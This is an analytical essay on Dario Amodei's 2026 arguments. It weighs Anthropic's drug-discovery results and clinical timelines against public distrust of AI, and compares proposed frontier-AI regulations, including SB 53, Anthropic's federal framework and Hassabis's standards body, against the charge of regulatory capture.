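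Amodei made his largest promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI. As Fortune (2026) recounts, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This could prevent nearly all infectious disease, greatly reduce deaths from cancer, and provide effective treatments for genetic disorders and Alzheimer's. The five to ten years begin when sufficiently powerful AI arrives, so the deadline has not passed. When he says that AI companies have not delivered "yet", he is admitting that they still have a promise to keep, not that his forecast was wrong.

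Anthropic came to biology recently. Its first product in the field, Claude for Life Sciences, connected Claude to software that laboratories already used. SiliconANGLE (2025) described its release in October 2025 as the company's first attempt at the life sciences. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a much bigger product, Claude Science, an app that brings together tools researchers commonly use and keeps a record of the work that others can check (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

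At the launch event, Anthropic also announced that it would look for drugs itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, it would concentrate on neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and on the preclinical stage, before anyone tests a drug in people. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the company opened its own biology laboratory in September.

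This was the program Amodei meant in August when he mentioned "early glimmers". In the wording that users of the discussion site Hacker News copied from the post, he hoped for some early glimmers in the coming months and "incredible results" in the coming years. Ma's account could suggest that the glimmers already existed. Amodei named no project or disease. He also promised that when Anthropic had accomplished something real, the whole world would hear about it as loudly as possible.

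### Laboratory results

The first possible glimmer came three days later, in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). The company had asked two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target and blocking or activating it. Staff gave the models a long prompt, access to scientific papers and specialist design software, and 24 to 48 hours to work, but no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

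Claude produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets. About 27% of its designs (354 of 1,320) attached to their targets, while Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for such work. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several expert groups had struggled with, but Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, failed. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface was confirmed to work.

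The result is impressive, and outside laboratories did the testing. But Anthropic says that a protein that binds tightly is only the first step toward a drug, and that small binders like these are not a standard type of medicine. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, do something useful there and avoid harming the patient.

The experiment also bears on the argument from honesty. Anthropic was not offering protein design for general access in Claude Fable 5 because the same skill could help someone develop a biological weapon. The company could hardly advertise the medical benefits without mentioning this risk, since biologists would want to know why they could not use that model for their work.

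In the autumn, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that Claude had made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average. The earlier experiment had allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, more than most protein designers can afford. Anthropic released the faster code for anyone to use.

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on October 27, most closely matches what Amodei had promised. It covers work with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and the biotechnology company Generate Biomedicines, as well as Anthropic's own search for drugs against rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reported that scientists had used Claude to make components of a cancer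 therapy 70% smaller while increasing cell activity tenfold. Faster document review is useful office work, but it will probably not change many people's minds about AI.

### Clinical trials and approved treatments

A laboratory result becomes a treatment only after trials in people, and most candidates fail. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's health law center, points out that even a very sophisticated model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients. It says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, should reward AI that produces better evidence and reject the use of AI to bypass proof.

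At the Claude Science launch, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, said that a finished drug candidate now takes about twelve years to reach approval, according to The Decoder. About 40% of that time is spent waiting for information and for organizations to act, and AI could cut this sharply. It could do much less to shorten animal tests and human trials, because bodies respond at their own speed. Narasimhan thought the twelve years could fall to seven or eight. Removing the whole 40% would leave a little over seven, so his estimate assumes that AI eliminates most of the waiting.

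He also thought the success rate could double, from 8% to 16%. That would be a huge gain for an industry that has produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years, but about five candidates in six would still fail. On these figures, a candidate that Anthropic finished at the end of 2026 would reach pharmacies around 2034, if it worked. Voters are deciding about data centers now, so even if Amodei is right about what would restore trust, it will probably come too late for most of the fights that worry Baker.

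These estimates could turn out too gloomy if AI improves enough to predict which drugs will fail in people, since developers could then skip many of the trials that now waste years. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes real progress in designing proteins and antibodies, but says work on the causes of disease and on matching patients to drugs is at an early stage. Predicting which drugs will fail would require solving both of those problems.

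By December 2026, Anthropic had not announced any approved medicine or human trial from its own drug programs. Its effect on patients was indirect, through drugmakers that use Claude. MedCity News reported that Bristol Myers Squibb screens all of its small-molecule candidates with AI before they reach a laboratory, and that Boerner expected to beat the company's target of cutting development times by 30%. Patients may eventually get some drugs sooner because of this, but they will have no easy way to know that AI helped.

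Other companies had got further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It tested the drug in a small, short trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks and published the results in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some.

Patients have benefited from narrower kinds of AI for years. By 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans, but few patients could name one. Delivered benefits can change opinion only if people notice them and credit AI, and a slightly more accurate scan does little to make people do either.

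### Whether cures would restore trust

Amodei expects the cures to win people over if they arrive, but Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, relays a good objection from an OpenAI employee. She wrote that the drug industry constantly delivers medical advances yet remains one of the least trusted industries. She thought people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power.

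TNFα, the target that Opus 4.8 managed to hit, illustrates her point. The arthritis drug Humira works by blocking TNFα and has helped many people. Patients who are grateful for it can still resent its maker, AbbVie, which used patents and settlements to keep cheaper copies off the American market until 2023, more than four years after they reached Europe.

Commenters on Hacker News raised the same worry about AI. One pointed to gene therapies that few people can afford and HIV treatments that do not reach everyone in poor countries, and argued that a cure might as well not exist for someone who cannot get it. Others complained that Amodei had skipped over jobs, electricity prices and scams. The commenters are self-selected, so their comments are weak evidence of how common these views are. But someone who has lost a job to AI may not feel compensated by a cancer drug, especially if their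 insurance no longer covers it.

Vaccines are perhaps the best test of Amodei's theory, since few technologies have done as much obvious good. Americans celebrated when the Salk polio vaccine succeeded in 1955. Within weeks, defective batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. Most parents still returned to the vaccine after the government tightened its checks.

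The Covid-19 vaccines were at least as great an achievement. They arrived in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and saved millions of lives. But Roy Perlis and colleagues, who surveyed adults in all 50 states, found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024. Gratitude in the first weeks of the pandemic probably inflated the starting figure, and much of the anger was about closed schools and vaccine mandates. Even so, the vaccines did not stop the decline, though the government provided them for free.

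One likely reason for the difference is that Americans trusted their government far more in the 1950s than in 2020. That trust helped them accept the vaccine and forgive a disaster. The later vaccines did not create trust among people who lacked it. Two cases cannot prove much, but they are a problem for Amodei's argument. If he is right that the distrust is decades old, an AI cure for cancer would arrive in conditions more like 2020 than 1955.

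He could fairly answer that most American adults took a Covid-19 vaccine. People often use and value a product without trusting its maker, as they already do with AI. So cures might lead people to welcome AI in hospitals but still leave them suspicious of Anthropic or unwilling to live near a data center.

Anthropic's choice of neglected diseases partly answers the question of who will benefit, because it starts with patients whom the market has ignored. R&D World reports that the company also wanted to gain experience and to build credibility with the drug companies that buy Claude Science. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the leaders of Anthropic's life sciences work, did not say what the company would do with a promising candidate once it was ready for human trials. Someone would have to pay for those trials and then set the drug's price. Anthropic could make commitments about both long before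 it has a drug to sell, and people who doubt its promises about cancer could check whether it kept those commitments.

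## Amodei's case for regulating frontier companies, and the charge of regulatory capture

In his first post of August 15, Amodei attributed the choice Baker posed between concentrating AI and distributing it to a Silicon Valley habit of equating regulation with regulatory capture, and regulatory capture with concentration of power. He wrote that many people outside the industry instead expect regulation to restrain companies and help ordinary people. He agreed with neither group because he thought a rule's effect depends on what it contains.

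His case therefore depends on the details of particular rules. He cited two California bills, federal testing of models, an open letter from AI company employees and Hassabis's proposed standards body. The texts mostly support his claim that such rules can favor small competitors over big ones. But he overstated some of the exemptions, and SB 53, the only item he cited that is law, imposes less on frontier companies than he implied.

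### Scaling laws and the cost of keeping up

Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation, mainly the scaling laws, which he helped discover at OpenAI. In 2020, he, Jared Kaplan and eight colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to C raised to the power of −0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. Cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much computing power again, so very soon only the richest developers can afford another step.

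The same formula also means that each extra dollar improves a model less. A challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power is only one step behind. To argue that scaling laws concentrate power, Amodei must also assume that a small lead in quality is worth a great deal. This could be true if nearly all customers want the best model, or if the best model speeds up research on its successor so that the lead grows. He seems to believe the latter, since he wrote in his June essay that AI's ability to build better AI may accelerate growth further, but his post did not spell this out.

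The strongest evidence against Amodei from that summer was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Axios reported that it came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei responded by pointing to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In a July statement that Anthropic published, he wrote that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, developers who rely on distillation can stay close to the frontier only while they have better models to copy.

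Amodei also argued that open-weight models shift power to whoever has the most chips. A company with a million chips could run a free model as an enormous workforce of AI agents, while a person with a laptop might not be able to run it at all. He thought the main owners of chips were roughly the frontier labs, and perhaps hardware providers.

This is partly right, but the shift matters more than he acknowledged. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, including from SpaceX. If everyone could download the best model, Anthropic would lose control over access to it, and the companies that own the chips would gain power. Many of those companies rent chips to anyone who pays, and none of them could cut off everyone's access to the model at once. A few large companies would still have most of the power, but customers could leave any one of them more easily.

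### Courts and regulators

Amodei compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people."

Courts do this by having judges apply published rules, not letting either side choose the judge, and allowing the loser to appeal. We can check whether Amodei's own proposals have these features. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for a federal law under which a government agency could block or restrict models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework lists several ways to stop the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could make the agency sue in court rather than impose penalties itself, allow it to act only on listed violations, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge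 its decisions through fast judicial review.

The proposal is weaker on how evaluators are chosen. Developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would be much closer to how courts assign judges. But Anthropic presents this as an option, and a law without random assignment would give companies more influence over their evaluators than a defendant has over a court.

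Amodei had not always wanted this much regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good safety rules. Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy had taught him that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were not covered. He therefore supported laws that made companies disclose what they were doing. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

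Opponents of regulation could use his 95% figure against him by arguing that if Anthropic could not predict the important risks when it wrote rules for itself, Congress will probably do worse. Amodei would limit the rules to four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and let an agency update the details. This reduces the problem but gives the agency more discretion, which people who worry about capture want to avoid.

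### What each rule requires

*California SB 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

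The law still places some duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, although Amodei wrote that it "completely" exempts companies below that threshold. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law firm Latham & Watkins likewise notes that several provisions apply to all frontier developers, though most apply only to large ones. But the duties on smaller developers are light. The report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most developers would publish anyway. Companies that have never trained a frontier model, including nearly all startups, have no duties under the law.

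SB 53 also places little burden on large developers. According to its text, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. Legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law is more lenient with small companies, but it is hard to see how it slows down large ones.

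An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), could have applied to a startup before it had sold anything. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. It also covered developers who spent over $10 million on substantial further training of such a model. Amodei said that SB 1047's threshold was lower than SB 53's and that Anthropic had objected to this, but the two thresholds measure different things.

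Those developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, be able to shut their models down, and pay for an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, in part because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This is a drawback of Amodei's approach, since exempting small competitors to protect them also leaves their models unexamined.

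Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, describe each significantly more capable model, protect their weights from theft, and give an outside evaluator access to their best models. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue.

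Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted an agency that could block models from its first day, but under the framework, lawmakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later.

Amodei said Anthropic had also asked CAISI and the White House to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. In his post, he did not say which models would count as frontier models or what the tests would involve. This approach would help challengers that are well behind, but they would face the full tests once they caught up.

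The open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", contains even less about exemptions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The full text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, contains no threshold and no request that anyone slow down yet. Amodei described a system that would slow the very best models but let others catch up, and he acknowledged that Anthropic preferred this version. Such a system would hurt the leaders, as he says, but only up to a point, because challengers could catch up with them but not overtake them. That limit might suit a company that already had the most customers.

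Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested an American standards body that would classify models as frontier models based on their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would need a frontier model to pass the review before they could deploy it in the US. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but weaker models would be exempt.

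### An example with three developers

Suppose a frontier company trains its best model with 10²⁷ operations for $1 billion and earns $40 billion a year. A mid-sized challenger uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $150 million. It earns $200 million, spends $700 million on research and development, and is several months behind the frontier company. An open-weight publisher uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $50 million, and has a research budget of $200 million, but its methods are efficient enough that its model matches the frontier company's on most tests.

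| | Frontier company | Challenger | Open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Short report on each model, incident reports | Nothing |
| SB 1047, had it become law | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly audit | Same as the frontier company | Nothing |
| Anthropic's June framework | Risk reports, outside evaluation, possible block on release | Nothing | Nothing |
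| Hassabis's standards body | Review before release | Nothing | Review before release |

Small changes in the challenger's spending would change which rules apply to it. If its training run had cost $90 million, SB 1047 would not have applied. If it raised money and increased its research budget to $1.1 billion, it would have to meet every requirement in Anthropic's framework, even with revenue of only $200 million. A company in that position has rich investors, but it is also the kind of competitor most likely to threaten Anthropic. Amodei's claim that his proposals help challengers is therefore more accurate for small companies than for serious rivals.

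Anthropic's documents differ on whether this publisher's model would need testing. In his July statement, Amodei said that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing. But the June framework would not cover this publisher, however dangerous its model, because it earns and spends too little. Anthropic says in the framework that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Hassabis's proposal has one from the start, so it would cover this model but make no allowance for its publisher's small size.

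### Testing open-weight models

Amodei's July statement answered the industry letter supporting open-weight models. Willison says 235 companies signed the letter, which argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. According to Axios, when Anthropic did not sign, Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business.

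Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would mostly protect companies like his from competition. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He therefore proposed a crackdown on large-scale distillation in addition to chip controls. He also feared that people would use open models to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, against which a defense could take years, and he wanted testing to address this risk.

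Testing might still amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Anthropic's framework would let the agency act against a model that poses a significant risk "even taking active safeguards into account." A closed model can have filters that block dangerous questions, and its developer can watch for misuse, but someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. An evaluator applying the same standard to two equally capable models could therefore pass the closed one and fail the open one.

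Supporters of SB 1047 faced this objection in 2024. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, their guide to the bill, said developers could release open models if they tested the models and reasonably determined that they were safe enough. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a publisher would not have had to switch off other people's copies. But the publisher would have had to consider how others might modify the model, which is much harder to test than the model's behavior at release. That work could cost a small publisher more than it would cost a frontier company that already has a large safety team.

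Amodei answers that tests should determine how much risk openness adds. He mentioned research that might make open-weight models safer, including work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, since nobody should publish a model that can help a novice start a pandemic. But his promise to "leave room" for open-weight models then depends on test results nobody has yet.

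He also admitted that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Otherwise, a Chinese company could publish a model that had failed an American test, and people could download it. American publishers would face extra costs while the danger remained. Amodei thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, which is plausible, but he offered no evidence that it would.

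### The charge of capture

Sacks had made his accusation long before the podcast. In October 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser, he responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

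In August 2026, TechFeed reports, Sacks supported the charge by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry acquires regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit, while the public is too scattered to resist. Sacks added that Anthropic had hired several AI officials from the Biden administration and understood the process well.

In a 1971 article, Stigler gave as one example the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. New airlines needed the board's permission to compete, and he pointed out that it had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Amodei's preferred model, the FAA, also regulates aviation, but it assesses whether an aircraft is safe, regardless of how many airlines already fly a route. A law that lets officials decide whether a market needs another competitor is much easier to capture in Stigler's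 sense than one with a published safety test.

Safety regulators can also fail by becoming too friendly with the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This may be the more likely kind of capture with AI, because few people outside the leading companies understand the most advanced models. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator that copied the companies' proposals might place little burden on anyone and still give the public false confidence.

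California's experience fits this worry better than it fits Sacks's original charge. SB 53 became law two weeks before his post and imposed no requirements on a typical startup. In a later statement on complying with the law, Anthropic recommended that national rules also cover only established developers of the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had passed. A company trying to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to favor rules that exempt most of them, but an industry could plausibly prefer rules it already follows.

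Sacks later had a stronger case against an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that by late November he was pointing out that leading models used about 100 times as many.

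This is a serious criticism of the threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations acceptable but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It has since asked for a threshold ten times lower, even though the best models have become much larger. There is reason to lower it, since better methods let developers get more capability from the same computing power. But computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold based on computing power alone would soon cover ordinary startups.

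How much this matters depends on the financial conditions attached to the threshold. Under the June framework, a company that earned under $500 million from AI and spent under $1 billion on research would be exempt no matter how much computing power it used. With those conditions, Sacks's prediction would come true only for startups that grew into very large businesses, as some will. His criticism would be fully justified if a bill left those conditions out.

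### Delays and the lead over China

Sacks's phrase "a DMV for AI" was mainly a complaint about delays. According to Kahn, Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and thought China would not adopt the same constraints. He had made the same argument in June, when Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quoted him as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted.

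A 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of such a lead. But if every American model were delayed this way, the public would stay a month behind rather than fall further behind with each release, because developers could work on their next model while testers examined the last one. Developers could also keep using the new model in their own research, as long as the rules covered only release. A delay might also slow Chinese developers a little, since they can't distill a model they have no access to.

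Sacks would be right if the reviews took much longer. Hassabis proposes that developers hand over their models up to 30 days before release, but he sets no deadline for the body to reach a decision. Once passing the review became compulsory, a short-staffed body could delay a model for months. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless the agency goes to court. Congress would then have to fund enough testers to make the deadline realistic.

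Hassabis says his standards body could coordinate a deliberate slowdown if the situation became serious enough, and the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories want governments to be ready for one. A slowdown could cause a delay of far more than a month, and a one-sided slowdown could use up the whole lead, which is why the signatories asked for an international effort.

Sacks saw Kimi K3 as support for his view. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that it could win at AI the same way. But the Chinese model caught up while the United States had no mandatory approval process for frontier models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point in *An open letter to David Sacks*, a reply to an earlier statement by Sacks, agreeing that China was closing the gap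 but denying that too much American regulation was the reason.

China also regulates AI more than Sacks suggests. Kahn notes that its rules on labeling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Since 2023, China has also required many chatbots to pass a government security assessment before they are offered to the public. Officials care largely about political content, so the assessments are little evidence of whether China would test for biological risks. But they suggest that a country can require approval before release and still produce models that alarm people in Silicon Valley.

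### FINRA, film ratings and lawsuits

Hassabis's comparison with FINRA quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box, Fortune (2026) reported. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches for market manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations explain.

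FINRA has some protections against capture. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it, and small, medium and large brokerage firms each elect some of the industry's governors. The SEC must approve most new rules after inviting public comment. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024, an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

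An AI version would depend on far fewer companies than FINRA does. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm pays for most of it or dominates its elections. Perhaps half a dozen companies would count as frontier labs, and they would supply most of the AI body's money. Hassabis also wants them to help develop the first tests, because they have most of the expertise. He proposes a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and he wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. Those measures are sensible, but a government agency would have to supervise the body very actively, because so few members could easily coordinate.

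The hosts and guests of the August 21 All-In episode discussed a different model, the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. The film industry has rated its own movies since 1968 without reporting to the government, and Musk reportedly favored this approach for AI. Critics of a FINRA-style body thought it would protect established companies and slow innovation, according to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), an automated summary.

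Film ratings are cheap and fast, and they have kept the government from censoring movies. But the industry had little reason to enforce them strictly. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission examined 44 films rated R for violence and found that studios had marketed 35 of them to children under 17. Enforcement improved after the government published such findings, so even this system worked better with outside checks. An industry body that misjudged what information about viruses an AI model could provide could do far more damage than a wrong rating that lets a teenager see a violent film.

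Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that by September, Sacks wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability lawsuits rather than an approval process. The advantage is that no official can hold up a release, and the companies, which know their products best, have to judge the risk. But liability works poorly for the harms that most worry Amodei, such as an engineered pandemic. The damage could be many times what any company could pay, and the victims would have to prove which model had helped cause it.

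Liability could also burden open-weight publishers more than testing would. A publisher that passes a test knows it has met the requirement, but under liability it might be held responsible years later for what strangers do with its model. Europe's new product liability rules, which start on December 9, exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. The exemption would help a university, but probably not a company that releases open models to attract paying customers.

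### A variety of models

LeCun objects that society needs AI systems with varied values, just as it needs varied media. Even a fast and cheap approval process would worry him if it led every model to reflect its examiners' outlook.

The history of printing, one of his own comparisons, gives his argument some support. From 1557, the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London trade guild, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to hunt down illegal presses. The guild in turn helped the government suppress books. After the licensing system lapsed in 1695, the number of printers and newspapers grew.

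Amodei can reply that his tests would not examine opinions. An evaluator can check whether a model can help make a biological weapon without knowing how it answers questions about abortion or taxes. Most of the models that give society its variety would also be too weak to need testing. But the list of tests could grow. Hassabis would already include checks for deception and for good practices such as watermarking images. These seem harmless, but as the list grows, the body will make more judgments about good behavior for everyone. Limiting the agency to named risks, as Anthropic suggests, would guard against this better than a general promise to be fair.

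### Restaurants, cars and the cost of compliance

Kahn began his comparison with San Francisco's restaurants by quoting a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop there must follow more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn said this was still true of federal rules. He also pointed out that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation isn't the main reason a few carmakers dominate the market.

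These examples show that regulation doesn't always lead to monopoly, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A person can open a restaurant with a modest loan, so thousands of restaurants can survive the cost of inspections. An industry with only a few leading companies could lose an important competitor to a much smaller burden.

The comparison with cars even supports Sacks's argument a little. The DMV tests drivers, but carmakers don't need any American agency to approve a new model's safety before they sell it, although the Environmental Protection Agency must certify its emissions. They certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of the cars later and can order a recall. This works because carmakers can repair cars they have already sold. A company can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall open weights. Testing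 before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, whose publishers are often the least able to pay for it.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides better evidence of how compliance costs affect competition. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of nearly every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics companies, received visitors' data from more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these providers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, the websites were using about as many providers as before.

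Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that vanished had few users, and some may have mishandled people's data, so the public lost less than one might assume from these figures. But some apps that developers never made would have become popular.

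These studies support the general worry behind Sacks's argument, because the GDPR probably strengthened large companies, at least for a while, even though nobody designed it to help Google. They also support Amodei's remedy of exempting small companies. The GDPR gives those companies only minor exemptions, while SB 53 and the June framework exempt most of them completely.

Small companies may still lose customers to large ones even if they are exempt. In the study, website owners could choose which providers to keep, and they seem to have considered the big ones safer. A hospital or bank might similarly prefer an AI model that had passed a federal test to an exempt one that nobody had examined. Hassabis writes that being designated a frontier lab "would carry significant prestige," which would put companies without the label at a disadvantage. The government could reduce this effect by offering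 the same tests to exempt developers who want them, at a price small companies can afford.

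## Commentators who faulted both men

Baker wanted Amodei to speak more positively about AI, and Amodei blamed the backlash on a long-standing distrust of companies and government. A third group of writers thought both positions were too easy on the industry. They argued that Americans dislike AI because of what AI companies do and what AI does to people. If so, more positive statements from Amodei would not help much, and neither would pointing out that people were already suspicious.

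Most of these writers published opinion columns or newsletters, and none tested what changes people's minds. Other outlets only relayed the posts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) repeated a TechCrunch report, Сизов's *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (2026) is a Ukrainian version of the same report, and Webrazzi's *Anthropic CEO’su Dario Amodei* (2026) summarized Amodei's explanation in Turkish. These articles spread his diagnosis widely, but they are not evidence that anyone agreed with it.

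### Distrust with reasons behind it

Wilkins (2026) complained that executives still treat public anger as a communication problem in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, an opinionated article published on the technology site Futurism on August 24. He wrote that they call it an issue of trust, "an entirely subjective concept," and hope to get past it with "a little razzle-dazzle." He argued that people are angry because AI makes their lives worse for the benefit of a few powerful corporations, and because data centers are nearly impossible to live next to.

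Wilkins's main example was Zuckerberg, whose essay promised that AI would free up people's time. Wilkins pointed out that news came out that same month that Meta's chief technology officer had berated one of the company's workers. The charge fits Zuckerberg, and perhaps Baker, better than Amodei, who had rejected "a glitzy marketing campaign" in the passage that Willison quoted. But part of it applies to Amodei too. He wrote that ordinary people "always suspect" companies of some new trick, which makes the suspicion sound like a habit and leaves open whether it is correct.

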